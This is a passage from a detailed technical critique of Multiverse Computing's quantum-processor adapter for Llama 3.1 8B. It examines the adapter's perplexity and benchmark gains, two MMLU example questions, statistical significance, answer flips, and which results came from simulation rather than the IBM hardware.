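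Newer and much stronger models still have this problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 expected from random guessing with confidence that matched its accuracy. A small adapter that reliably reduced overconfidence would be more valuable than one that lowers perplexity by 1.4%.

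Multiverse's adapter may have had some effect of this kind. Its training minimised cross-entropy, which, like the Brier score, is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the true ones. Part of the 0.014-nat gain could therefore come from better-calibrated next-word predictions. It is not known whether the model's confidence in whole answers also became better calibrated, but this would be easy to check. The team already ran the adapted model on MMLU, which the harness normally scores by comparing the probabilities of the four options. Those probabilities would be enough to calculate ECE and the Brier score for both models without using the quantum processor again.

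### A single result without error bars

The paper gives one perplexity for the adapted model and does not say how much it might vary. The variation would come from the training and the choice of test articles. Scoring the same model again on the same text should add almost none. *zip2zip++*, which ran similar tests on other collections of text, reports that its scores are reproducible to within 0.0001.

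Retraining the adapter with the text in a different random order would give slightly different parameters and a slightly different perplexity. The paper reports no repeated training runs for Llama. In one experiment on SmolLM2, the team replaced the adapter with several kinds of random matrix, using three random seeds for each, and reported the spread of the results. They reported only one result for the trained adapter in that comparison.

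*The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), a paper on removing weights from Llama 3.1 8B, does report perplexities with spreads, such as 10.18 ± 0.04 and 17.65 ± 0.14, which are variations of 0.4% and 0.8%. If Multiverse's adapters varied by similar amounts, a 1.4% gain would probably recur in repeated runs, though its exact size would be uncertain. But removing weights is a very different procedure, so the comparison is only rough.

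The paper's figures contain small inconsistencies. The unmodified SmolLM2 has a perplexity of 24.10 in one table and 24.19 in another, a difference of 0.4%. The compressed version appears as 35.21, 35.29 and 35.31. An adapter fixed at the identity, which should change nothing, scored 35.27 against a baseline of 35.21, although the paper describes the two as exactly equal. Differences in software or numerical precision could explain all of this. But the 0.4% difference is more than a quarter of the percentage gain reported for Llama, so it matters whether Llama's scores of 8.877 and 8.752 came from identical settings.

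The choice of articles is easier to deal with. Both models read the same 62 documents, and an article that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so subtracting their scores cancels much of the variation. Using only the scores the harness has already computed, the team could calculate the gain for each article, then repeatedly draw random sets of 62 gains, with replacement, and see how much the average varies. The gains for each article would also show whether the adapter helped on most of them or whether its 1.4% gain came from a few.

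## Which science questions did the adapted model get right that the base model missed?

The adapted model correctly answered one astronomy question and one college biology question, both from MMLU, that the base model got wrong. These are the only questions for which Aizpurua and colleagues print individual Llama answers in their paper.

| | Astronomy | College biology |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of the jovian planets have rings? | Gene flow between populations results in: |
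| Option A | Neptune | increase in genetic homogeneity |
| Option B | Uranus | increase in deleterious mutations |
| Option C | Saturn | increased speciation likelihood |
| Option D | all of the above | disruption of Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium |
| Answer key | D | A |
| Base model | C | D |
| Adapted model | D | A |

The jovian planets are the four giant planets, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Gene flow is the movement of genes from one population into another, for example when animals migrate and breed with the residents.

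The team first compared the models using *greedy decoding*, in which a model always picks its most probable next token. This gives the same answer every time, but it can make a tiny difference in probability look decisive. If one model gives "Saturn" a probability of 50.1% and "all of the above" 49.9%, and the other model gives the reverse, the first will always be wrong and the second always right. To rule this out, the researchers asked both models each question 20 more times at each of three *temperatures*.

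### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with exactly the probability it has computed. At any other temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> / (p<sub>1</sub><sup>1/T</sup> + p<sub>2</sub><sup>1/T</sup> + …)

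A temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already ahead. As T approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding.

At 0.2, the lowest temperature the team used, the exponent is 5, which magnifies small leads a great deal. Suppose a model is choosing between just two answers, one right and one wrong:

| Chance of the right answer at temperature 1.0 | At 0.7 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 88% |
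| 45% | 43% | 27% |

The gap grows from 15 percentage points at a temperature of 1 to about 61 points at 0.2. Every column uses the same models, and only the sampling rule changes.

### Twenty answers at each temperature

The paper gives the resampling results as percentages. The table converts them to counts and adds a p-value for each comparison. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both models were equally likely to answer correctly.

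| Question and temperature | Base model correct | Adapted model correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, 0.2 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0.00007 |
| Astronomy, 0.7 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0.20 |
| Astronomy, 1.0 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0.20 |
| Astronomy, all | 19 of 60 (32%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 0.00005 |
| Biology, 0.2 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 0.00001 |
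| Biology, 0.7 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.19 |
| Biology, 1.0 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.51 |
| Biology, all | 11 of 60 (18%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 0.0001 |

The p-values come from *Fisher's exact test*, which works by counting arrangements. At a temperature of 0.2, the models together gave 23 correct astronomy answers in 40 attempts. If the adapter made no difference, those 23 could have fallen anywhere among the 40. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(40, 23), or about 88.7 billion, possible arrangements. The adapted model gets 18 or more of the correct answers in

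C(20,18) × C(20,5) + C(20,19) × C(20,4) + C(20,20) × C(20,3) = 3,043,800

of them. Dividing gives a probability of 0.000034. Doubling this, to include equally large differences in the base model's favour, gives 0.00007.

The adapted model did better in all six comparisons, but only the two at temperature 0.2 are statistically significant on their own. Their p-values are well below both the commonly used threshold of 0.05 and the threshold of about 0.008 set by a strict correction for running six tests. The other four comparisons have p-values above 0.05. Combining all three temperatures gives a clear difference for both questions, but most of that difference comes from the lowest temperature. Without it, the p-values are 0.04 for astronomy and 0.11 for biology.

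A large gap at temperature 0.2 was likely from the start, because the researchers noticed these questions when the models' greedy answers differed, and sampling at 0.2 is close to greedy decoding. Higher temperatures better test how far the underlying probabilities moved, but 20 attempts are too few to measure this well. For astronomy at 1.0, the gap is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take at least 60 attempts per model, and detecting the 15-point biology gap would take about 160.

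The two-answer example above fits the astronomy results fairly well. A model with a 60% chance of the right answer at a temperature of 1 should be right about 88% of the time at 0.2, and the adapted model scored 60% and 90%. A model starting at 45% should score about 27% at 0.2, and the base model scored 25%. At 1.0 the base model scored 35%, two correct answers fewer than the expected 45%, which is well within chance. The example is simplified, because a real answer can involve more than two options and several tokens, but it suggests that the contrast between 25% and 90% could come from a fairly modest shift in a model that was already nearly undecided, since any small change flips such questions most easily.

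The adapted model was less dependable in biology, where it was right half the time at a temperature of 0.7. Multiverse Computing writes that the corrected answers "remained consistent" across temperatures. The adapted model did keep its lead over the base model, but at 1.0 it was wrong in 11 of 20 attempts. The base model scored 25% and 30% at the higher temperatures, about what random guessing among four options would produce.

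The team could have avoided the sampling noise by reporting the probabilities each model gave to options A, B, C and D, which would show directly how much the adapter shifted each answer. There is still good evidence that it shifted these two, because the greedy answers changed and resampling at low temperature confirmed this.

### How the examples were chosen

The p-values apply only to further attempts at these two questions by these two models. Repeating the questions more times would not show whether the adapter improves science answers in general. Aizpurua and colleagues describe searching MMLU for questions that the adapted model got right and the base model got wrong. They call the two they present "representative" but do not report how many they found, or how many questions the base model got right and the adapted model got wrong.

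MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so almost any change to a model will correct some answers by luck. If a useless modification corrected 0.5% of the answers and spoiled another 0.5%, overall accuracy would stay the same, but researchers would have about 70 corrected answers to choose from. Many of these would probably stay correct when resampled at low temperature, because the modification would have changed the model's preferred answer.

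The same selection also inflates the gains. Searching for questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong picks out unusually favourable cases, so the 65-point gaps at a temperature of 0.2 do not show the adapter's effect on a typical question. The SmolLM2 arithmetic examples have the same problem, because the team listed only questions on which the adapted model beat both comparison models.

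A fair comparison would count both the adapter's corrections and its new errors. If the adapter had no overall benefit, each change between right and wrong would be equally likely to be either. Suppose it made 60 corrections and 40 new errors. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance 5.7% of the time, so it would be only weak evidence of improvement. The paper's two examples would show little about general accuracy even if no other answers changed, because two changes would go the same way by chance 50% of the time.

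The team could have counted these questions, because it ran both models on all of MMLU. The models' overall scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so the adapter must have either corrected few answers or introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed. The paper does not give separate scores for astronomy or college biology. Those scores would be noisy, since one corrected answer among the 152 astronomy questions raises that subject's score by about 0.7 percentage points.

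### The astronomy question

The paper describes both questions as requiring "long-range contextual reasoning rather than simple recall". Long-range reasoning usually means connecting information that is far apart in a text, but the astronomy question and its options total only 14 words.

Answering the question takes one fact from an introductory course. Macmillan's *Jupiter and Saturn*, a chapter of an astronomy textbook, includes the question of whether Saturn is the only planet with rings. The answer is no, because all four giant planets have them. Davis (2022), in *Your guide to rings of the Solar System*, explains that people might think otherwise because Saturn's rings are visible with binoculars, while the dim rings of Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune are visible only with a large telescope or a spacecraft. The base model's answer, Saturn, matches this common misconception.

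A student who knows only that two of the four planets, Saturn and Uranus, have rings can rule out each single-planet answer, which leaves "all of the above". This takes a small step of reasoning, but students use this kind of elimination on any multiple-choice test.

The fact is treated as basic knowledge in MMLU's own astronomy test. A copy of the test on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data sets, includes another question about planetary rings. One option is that rings are known to exist around all of the jovian planets, which must be true because the correct answer is also "all of the above".

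The base model probably had this knowledge too, since it answered correctly in 19 of its 60 attempts. The adapter has too few parameters to store many facts, and it acts on every token the same way, whatever the subject. It is more likely to have somewhat raised the probability of an answer the base model could already give than to have added knowledge about Neptune.

The adapter could also have made the model more willing to choose combined options, such as "all of the above" or "A and B only", on any subject. This would often produce the correct answer on the astronomy test. In the Hugging Face copy, the combined option is correct for four of the first five questions that have one. The other question asks which countries have sent landers to Venus, and its key gives only the USSR, not the combined option of the USSR and the United States. Both explanations fit the same result on the question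 in the paper, so testing both models on questions where the combined option is wrong would show whether the adapter improved recall of planetary rings or just encouraged a useful guess.

### The biology question

The biology question is harder, and option D, though counted as wrong, is partly right. The *Hardy–Weinberg law* describes a population that is not evolving. Suppose a gene has two versions, or *alleles*, with frequencies p and q that add up to 1. A fraction p² of individuals carry two copies of the first allele, 2pq carry one of each, and q² carry two copies of the second. These fractions stay the same from one generation to the next if the population is large, mating is random and nothing else changes the allele frequencies.

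Gene flow can break this last condition. A genetics textbook from Macmillan lists the absence of migration among the law's assumptions. It also describes a simple model in which individuals from population I move into population II every generation. The numbers below are an example of that model in which migrants make up 10% of population II after each move:

| Generation | Allele frequency in I | Allele frequency in II | Gap |
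|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 1 | 80% | 26% | 54 points |
| 2 | 80% | 31.4% | 48.6 points |
| 10 | 80% | 59.1% | 20.9 points |

A is the keyed answer because gene flow makes the two populations more alike, which the textbook gives as one of gene flow's two main effects. Option C is wrong for the same reason. LibreTexts' *Gene Flow and Mutation* explains that gene flow acts strongly against speciation because it undoes the genetic differences that could eventually split a population into separate species. Option B is wrong because gene flow moves existing alleles and does not create mutations.

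But the same table also supports D. The allele frequency in population II changes every generation, which cannot happen in Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium. Just after the first migrants arrive, 32% of population II carry one copy of each allele, below the 38.5% expected in equilibrium at an allele frequency of 26%. One generation of random mating would correct this proportion, but each new group of migrants would disturb it again until the two populations had the same allele frequencies.

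Another MMLU biology question tests the same knowledge. In the Hugging Face copy, the test-taker must choose which of four conditions is not required for the Hardy–Weinberg law to hold, and the correct answer is that genes are exchanged with other populations. A student who learned from this question that gene exchange is incompatible with the law could reasonably choose D when asked what gene flow results in.

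Models can also get the connection wrong. A data set of repeated attempts at MMLU biology questions, also on Hugging Face, records 15 answers to the question about the law's conditions, nine of them correct. In one attempt, the model started by saying that the law allows gene flow, when the law actually rules it out.

Option A also has a weakness, because according to the textbook, gene flow's other main effect is to increase genetic variation *within* each population. In the example, the predicted share of individuals with one copy of each allele rises from 32% to 38.5% in population II, making that population less homogeneous. A is right only if "homogeneity" refers to the similarity between populations. The question's wording suggests this meaning, and most biology teachers would probably accept A as the best answer. But choosing it over D depends on which effect the question writer had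 in mind, as well as on knowing the biology.

### Audits of the answer key

Errors in MMLU are common enough to make checking the key worthwhile. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts review 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The rate varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Total questions | Sound, out of 100 checked | Unclear question or options | No correct option | Several correct options | Wrong key |
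|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 152 | 94 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| College biology | 144 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Virology | 166 | 43 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 33 |

College biology is among the more reliable subjects. The reviewers checked 100 of its questions, chosen at random, and marked none as having several correct options. There was a 69% chance that the gene-flow question was among them. If it was, the reviewers did not consider D correct enough to count as a second right answer.

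D is still less wrong than the other two options. The reviewers looked for each question's original source when they could, then used their own expertise to judge the answer key. Their categories included one for questions with a second correct answer but none for questions with a partly right one. Multiple-choice scoring doesn't give partial credit either, so the base model gets the same score for choosing D, a real consequence of gene flow between populations that differ, as it would for answering that gene flow makes new species more likely.

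## Did accuracy rise across whole benchmarks?

Accuracy on whole benchmarks barely changed. Aizpurua and colleagues report Llama's scores on three benchmarks, and the largest gain is 0.4 percentage points. Gains this small could easily be due to chance, and the paper doesn't give the counts needed to check.

| Benchmark | Questions | Base model | Adapted model | Difference | Standard error of each score |
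|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 69.3% | 69.5% | +0.2 points | 0.39 points |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.0% | 82.4% | +0.4 points | 0.67 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.4% | 70.4% | 0 | 0.46 points |

The paper gives each pair of scores without labels. Because the sentence compares the adapted model with the unmodified one, the first number in each pair should be the adapted model's, and the table lists the scores that way. If the order were reversed, both gains would be losses.

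### What the benchmarks ask

MMLU questions have four options. BoolQ gives the model a short passage and a yes-or-no question about it. HellaSwag gives the model the start of a description of an everyday scene, and the model has to pick the real ending from four options. The team used no worked examples in the prompts.

About 1% of the adapter's training text, or roughly 20 million tokens, came from BoolQ's training questions, which are separate from the test questions but have the same format. BoolQ is the only one of the three benchmarks listed as a source of training text, and it had the largest gain in the table.

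The team also ran LAMBADA, GSM8K and TriviaQA, but the paper gives no Llama scores for them. It reports differences within one percentage point "on knowledge benchmarks", which may not include LAMBADA or GSM8K. The missing scores matter because these tests require the model to produce an answer, such as the last word of a passage in LAMBADA or a short factual answer in TriviaQA, while the three in the table only require it to choose between given options.

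SmolLM2's scores don't establish that the adapters improve accuracy across whole benchmarks. Adapters with much larger blocks cut the compressed model's perplexity by 15%, but its MMLU accuracy only rose from 22.9% to 23.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. On BoolQ, compression alone raised the score from 43.0% to 48.7%, and the adapters then raised it to 51.8%. Compression is unlikely to have made the model better at reading, and the authors describe these BoolQ scores as near the noise floor.

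### A gain of about 28 questions

MMLU has 14,042 test questions according to both EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a testing tool, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives 14,079, citing MMLU's creators, but the 37 extra questions would make no practical difference.

A gain of 0.2 points is about 28 more correct answers. The paper rounds both scores to one decimal place, so the true number could be between about 14 and 42.

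The standard error shows how much a score would typically vary if the test had used a different set of similar questions. For a share p of correct answers on N questions, it is

√(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.694 × 0.306 / 14,042) = 0.0039

or 0.39 points, about twice the gain.

The overall score would also barely change if the adapter improved accuracy only in astronomy and college biology, the subjects of the two questions that the paper presents. Together they have 296 questions, 2.1% of MMLU, so a five-point gain in both would raise the overall score by only 0.1 points. The paper omits separate scores for the two subjects, each of which would have a standard error of nearly 4 points.

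### The paired test

The standard errors in the table overstate the uncertainty of the difference between the models. Both models answered the same questions, so much of the variation cancels, as it does with the WikiText articles. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that researchers can use this cancellation in controlled experiments to detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

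The standard method for right-or-wrong answers is *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question that both models got right or both got wrong. Suppose the adapter corrected g answers and spoiled l others. The test calculates

(g − l)² / (g + l)

If the adapter had no effect on accuracy, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A net gain of 28 answers makes the numerator 784, so the number exceeds 3.84 only if fewer than about 205 answers, or 1.5% of MMLU, changed between right and wrong.

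| Answers changed | Share of MMLU | Gained | Lost | Share that were gains | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 64 | 36 | 64% | 0.005 |
| 204 | 1.5% | 116 | 88 | 57% | 0.05 |
| 400 | 2.8% | 214 | 186 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 514 | 486 | 51% | 0.38 |

Every row has the same 0.2-point gain. The paper does not say how many answers changed, so nobody outside the team can tell which row is closest to the actual result. Because of rounding, the net gain could be anywhere from 14 to 42 answers, which puts the limit between about 50 and about 460 changed answers. For BoolQ, the gain is about 13 questions and the limit is about 44 changed answers.

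Results close to the threshold also depend on which version of the test researchers use. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, with a p-value of 0.049 under the usual approximation and 0.054 under the exact calculation. For Llama's 28 questions on MMLU, the exact version would lower the limit from about 205 changed answers to about 190.

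Kotawala also proposes a stricter standard, under which a benchmark should be large enough to detect a gap of the observed size in 80% of repeated tests. A net gain of 28 correct answers would meet it only if no more than about 100 answers changed. If 1.5% of answers changed, meeting the standard for a 0.2-point gain would take about 29,000 questions, twice as many as MMLU has. On one public leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between models did not meet the standard.

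### The same model on different chips

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler (of Amazon), Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared the same Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct model with several variants and counted the answers that changed. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Some variants had quantised weights, while others had identical weights but ran on different equipment.

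| Change to Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | Gained | Lost | Answers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| One chip instead of eight | 83 | 68 | 1.3% | +0.12 points |
| A100 chips instead of H100 | 104 | 79 | 1.5% | +0.21 points |
| 8-bit weights | 163 | 138 | 2.5% | +0.21 points |
| 8-bit weights and intermediate values | 443 | 407 | 7.1% | +0.30 points |
| 4-bit weights | 532 | 712 | 10.3% | −1.50 points |

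Moving the unmodified model to an older type of chip raised its score by 0.21 points, as much as the adapter's gain on MMLU. The weights were identical, so the model had not become more capable. Computers round the numbers inside a language model, usually to 16 bits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Different chips add in different orders, which can change the answer when two options are almost tied.

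The adapter deliberately alters the model's numbers, so it could have changed more answers than switching chips would. But it acts on only one of Llama's 224 large projection matrices, while quantisation usually affects nearly all of them. Neither comparison shows whether the true count is below 205.

Running Llama with the adapter fixed at the identity would be a useful control, because any changed answers would then come from rounding in the extra step. The team ran this control on SmolLM2, where perplexity shifted slightly, but reports none for Llama.

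The harness can save whether each answer was right. If those records exist, the test also requires no new runs, and Kübler's team provides a script for it. With such records, Kübler's team could confirm a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger Llama model on about 20,000 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already recommended publishing standard errors and paired differences alongside benchmark scores.

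Even a significant result would apply only to the one adapter the team trained. Amoussou and colleagues treat variation between question sets separately from variation between training runs, which they measured by training some of their modules three times.

### Why individual wins appear when accuracy is flat

Researchers who compress models call an answer's change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a *flip*. In the influential early paper *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) quantised five chat models in several ways. MMLU accuracy usually changed by less than two points, but between 0.26% and 13.62% of answers flipped.

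The clearest case is Yi-6B-chat with 8-bit numbers. Its MMLU accuracy was unchanged to two decimal places, but 3.62% of its answers, or about 508, switched between right and wrong. About half of these were gains, so a search like Multiverse's would have found about 250 examples of improvement.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) calls such gains "leapfrogs" and the losses "drops". Multiverse's search could by design find only leapfrogs.

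The near balance between gains and losses is harder to explain. Random damage to the model should cause many more losses than gains, because most answers are right to begin with and changing a right answer always makes it wrong. Even when a wrong answer changes, only one of the three other options is right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the *top margin*, the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and its second choice. A small disturbance can reverse a narrow margin but not a wide one, and models tend to have narrower margins when they are wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones.

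Their figures for a 4-bit version of that model show how this works. Out of every 1,000 questions:

| Original answer | Number | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 632 | 5.0%, or about 32 | 32 losses |
| Wrong | 368 | 13.2%, or about 49 | 24 gains, 25 still wrong |

Wrong answers were more than twice as likely to change as right ones. About half of the wrong answers that changed became right, compared with the third expected from a random choice. The right option was often the model's second choice. Although 56 answers per 1,000 flipped, the net loss was only eight correct answers per 1,000.

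*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the flip rate roughly equals the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in a model's probabilities. For example, if the probabilities of four options go from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 37%, 33%, 20% and 10%, the distance is 3 points. If the average distance were 3 points, the model's answers would flip on about 3% of questions. If the same relation holds for adapters, Multiverse's team could estimate how many answers its adapter flips without using the answer key.

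Researchers disagree about how much flips matter. Dutta and colleagues consider them a sign of hidden damage. The 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B lost less than one point on MMLU, but its score for written conversations, graded by GPT-4, fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10. Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also happen when only the hardware changes, so a count of flips alone is weak evidence about quality. Two of their 8-bit Llama variants had similar flip rates across all tests, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second was significantly less accurate than the original.

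Kübler's team is right that accuracy depends on the balance of gains and losses. But the conversation scores show that stable multiple-choice results don't rule out harm elsewhere. Flips can also be more common when a model writes out its answers. In a version of MMLU-Pro that required this, 4-bit weights flipped 20.5% of Llama's answers, twice the rate in the table. The most relevant check on Multiverse's adapter would be its GSM8K and TriviaQA scores, which are unpublished.

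### The version with 192 adapters

Multiverse's team also added 192 adapters to Llama, one in front of each of six of the seven projection matrices in all 32 layers. It left out the matrix with the widest input, which would have needed far more blocks. Perplexity on WikiText fell 5.45%, from 8.877 to 8.393. The paper doesn't give the number of parameters, but at 6,144 per adapter it would be about 1.18 million. The gain was almost four times that of the single adapter, with 192 times as many parameters.

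This version had the lowest perplexity of any adapted Llama in the paper, but it did worse than the original model on reasoning benchmarks. The paper does not report which benchmarks or how much worse it did, so the loss could be a fraction of a point or large enough to make the model useless for mathematics.

Aizpurua and colleagues attribute this to a "capacity-locality" trade-off between fluency and reasoning. More adapters can fit more of the patterns in the training text, which improves next-word prediction. But the original weights were trained to work with particular inputs, and rotating the inputs to nearly every matrix disturbs the calculations the model uses for reasoning. They conclude that adapters should go only in a few carefully chosen layers.

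The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The training text may matter just as much. Most of it was web text and only 6% was mathematics, so having more trainable parameters could have made the model imitate web pages more closely and lose more of the skills Meta had trained into it.

Amoussou and colleagues found an example of this in their 30-billion-parameter model, using a similar mix of text. They removed one layer and compared three versions with the original:

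| Version | Perplexity on C4 web text | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.31 | 88.5% |
| Layer removed, no training | 18.71 | 88.1% |
| Layer replaced by a trained quantum module | 15.10 | 83.3% |
| Layer replaced by a trained classical module | 14.32 | 83.0% |

Removing the layer made perplexity much worse but hardly affected the BoolQ score. Training either a quantum or a classical replacement on web text repaired most or all of the perplexity damage but lowered the BoolQ score by about five points. The authors consider this consistent with an effect of the training text rather than the module's design.

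That experiment replaced a layer, while Multiverse's adapters leave every layer in place, so the same thing may not have happened in Llama. Two further experiments could help distinguish between the explanations. Training all 192 adapters on text with much more mathematics and reasoning should reduce the losses if the original text caused them. Training versions with 5, 20 and 80 adapters on the original text would show whether reasoning declines steadily as adapters are added or only when they are added to particular layers.

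## Which results came from the quantum computer?

Only generated text, including the correct answers to the two science questions, came from the quantum computer. Ordinary computers trained the adapter and produced every perplexity score for Llama.

| Llama result | Where the computation ran |
|---|---|
| Training the adapter and choosing its layer | Ordinary computers |
| Perplexity of 8.877 (base model) | Ordinary computers, no adapter |
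| Perplexity of 8.752 (one adapter) | Simulation without hardware errors |
| Perplexity of 8.759 (one adapter) | Simulation with modelled hardware errors |
| Perplexity of 8.393 (192 adapters) | Simulation |
| MMLU, BoolQ and HellaSwag scores | Almost certainly simulation |
| Correct answers on planetary rings and gene flow | Quantum processor for the adapter, ordinary chips for the rest |
| The adapted model's 120 repeated answers to those questions | Not stated |

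### Training on ordinary computers

The paper's first author, Aizpurua Altuna, also contradicts the training claim in the Live Science headline. In *Towards Intelligent Quantum Computers*, slides for a June 2026 workshop, Aizpurua Altuna wrote, "The circuit is trained classically, only inference on quantum". Inference means running a trained model to produce text.

Training on the quantum processor itself would have been impractical. The training text had about 2 billion tokens, and the processor took about three minutes per token, so a single pass would have taken roughly 12,000 years. This estimate excludes the extra runs needed to work out how to adjust each parameter.

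### Two statements about perplexity

The paper and the company's own page disagree about where the 1.4% gain was measured:

| Source | Statement about perplexity |
|---|---|
| The paper's methods section | Computing it for a large dataset is "prohibitively costly on quantum hardware" |
| Multiverse Computing | It improved "with the entire adapter computation executed on the QPU" |

The methods section is right that the improved perplexity was not measured on the quantum chip. The company's page gives it as 8.752, the figure that the paper labels noiseless. A measurement on the chip would have included the chip's errors, and the team's simulation of those errors gives 8.759.

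The company's wording may be based on the paper, which is imprecise outside the methods section about which results came from the quantum computer. The abstract mentions execution on the IBM processor and the 1.4% improvement in the same sentence. The discussion describes the improvement as "verified on real quantum hardware". One caption says all the Llama perplexities come from the IBM machine, but then describes one as a classical simulation.

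Amoussou and colleagues, who used the same processor for their November follow-up, are much clearer about this. They describe all their perplexities as simulated and call measuring perplexity on the processor "out of reach by a wide margin". They estimate that the WikiText-2 test set would take about a million submissions at three circuits per token, which implies roughly 300,000 tokens. Llama's adapter needs 16 circuits per token, so the same text would take about five million circuits and nearly two years.

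A smaller measurement is feasible, since scoring 1,000 tokens on the processor would take about 53 hours. A sample of 1,000 tokens is too small to confirm an average gain of 1.4%, but it would show how closely the probabilities from the hardware match the simulated ones.

### Four hours for one answer

The quantum processor is in San Sebastián, in what IBM (2025) describes as Europe's first Quantum System Two. For every token, ordinary chips run Llama up to the adapter, and the quantum processor then runs one two-qubit circuit for each of the adapter's 1,024 groups of numbers.

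After translation into the chip's own gates, one such circuit has 12 fixed single-qubit rotations, three gates that link the two qubits, and nine angle adjustments, which happen in software and take no time on the chip. Software then picks 64 non-overlapping pairs of neighbouring qubits and combines their circuits into one wide circuit on 128 of the 156 qubits. The pairs run in parallel, so the wide circuit needs only 23 successive steps, compared with 19 for a single circuit. The processor runs 16 wide circuits, 8,192 times each, to cover all 1,024 groups. Llama's remaining layers can then run on ordinary chips.

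The first token took 3 minutes and 6 seconds. A full sequence took 1,328 circuits and 264 minutes. At 16 circuits per token, the sequence had 83 tokens, which took an average of 3 minutes and 11 seconds each. Those 83 tokens include the chat format's markers and the user's question as well as the answer, because the adapter acts on all of them.

The company's page refers to "thousands of circuits" per answer. This run had 1,328 wide circuits, or 84,992 if each pair of qubits counts separately.

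The qubits were idle for most of the session. IBM's *Workload usage*, a guide to how the company charges for processor time, gives typical durations for each part of a job. Applied to the 10.9 million shots in this run, they suggest the following breakdown:

| Part of the session | Typical duration | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and measurements | 50–100 microseconds per shot | 9–18 minutes |
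| Pauses between shots | 250 microseconds per shot | 45 minutes |
| Loading circuits | 2 seconds per batch | 3–44 minutes |
| Everything else | – | About 155–205 minutes |

The loading time depends on whether the software sent the 16 circuits for a token together or one at a time. "Everything else" presumably includes preparing the circuits, sending data back and forth and running the rest of Llama. Better software could cut much of this. The pauses are harder to shorten because, according to IBM, shorter pauses make errors in the qubits' starting state more likely. Even with no pauses or overhead, the chip would need more than six seconds per token.

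These times also mean that the benchmark scores must come from simulation, although the paper does not state this. At 264 minutes per question, MMLU's 14,042 questions would take seven years.

It is less clear whether the adapted model's 120 repeated answers to the science questions came from the quantum computer. At 264 minutes each, they would have occupied the processor for 528 hours, or 22 days. The actual time could be much lower, because the software could process each question once and reuse the result for all 60 answers to it. The answers still seem more likely to have come from a simulation. Unless the team clarifies this, the resampling percentages can't reliably be cited as hardware measurements.

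The paper also prints four answers that the smaller SmolLM2 gave on the processor. They are weak evidence of improvement, because the team also marked the original, uncompressed SmolLM2 correct on three of the four questions. One of those three answers names the liver as the largest organ, although the usual answer is the skin.

### Simulating the chip's errors

Since the team could not measure perplexity on the processor, it estimated how much the chip's errors would affect it. The simulation used the processor's own error rates:

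| Operation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Single-qubit gate | 0.0245% |
| Two-qubit gate | 0.178% |
| Reading one qubit | About 0.68% |

A circuit with 12 timed single-qubit gates, three two-qubit gates and two readouts has about a 2% chance of at least one error per shot. More than half of that chance comes from misreading a qubit.

The simulation treats gate errors as *depolarising*, which means that an error replaces the qubits' state with complete randomness, so all four outcomes become equally likely. If λ is the chance of such an error, an outcome with true probability p occurs with probability

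p′ = (1 − λ)p + λ/4

Adding up the gate errors gives a λ of about 0.0083 for one of Llama's circuits. The simulation then flips some measured bits to imitate misreadings, and finally adds the random variation from a limited number of shots.

Suppose the four rotated numbers should have sizes 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2:

| Outcome | True size | With gate errors | With misreadings too | Typical variation over 8,192 shots |
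|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.794 | ±0.003 |
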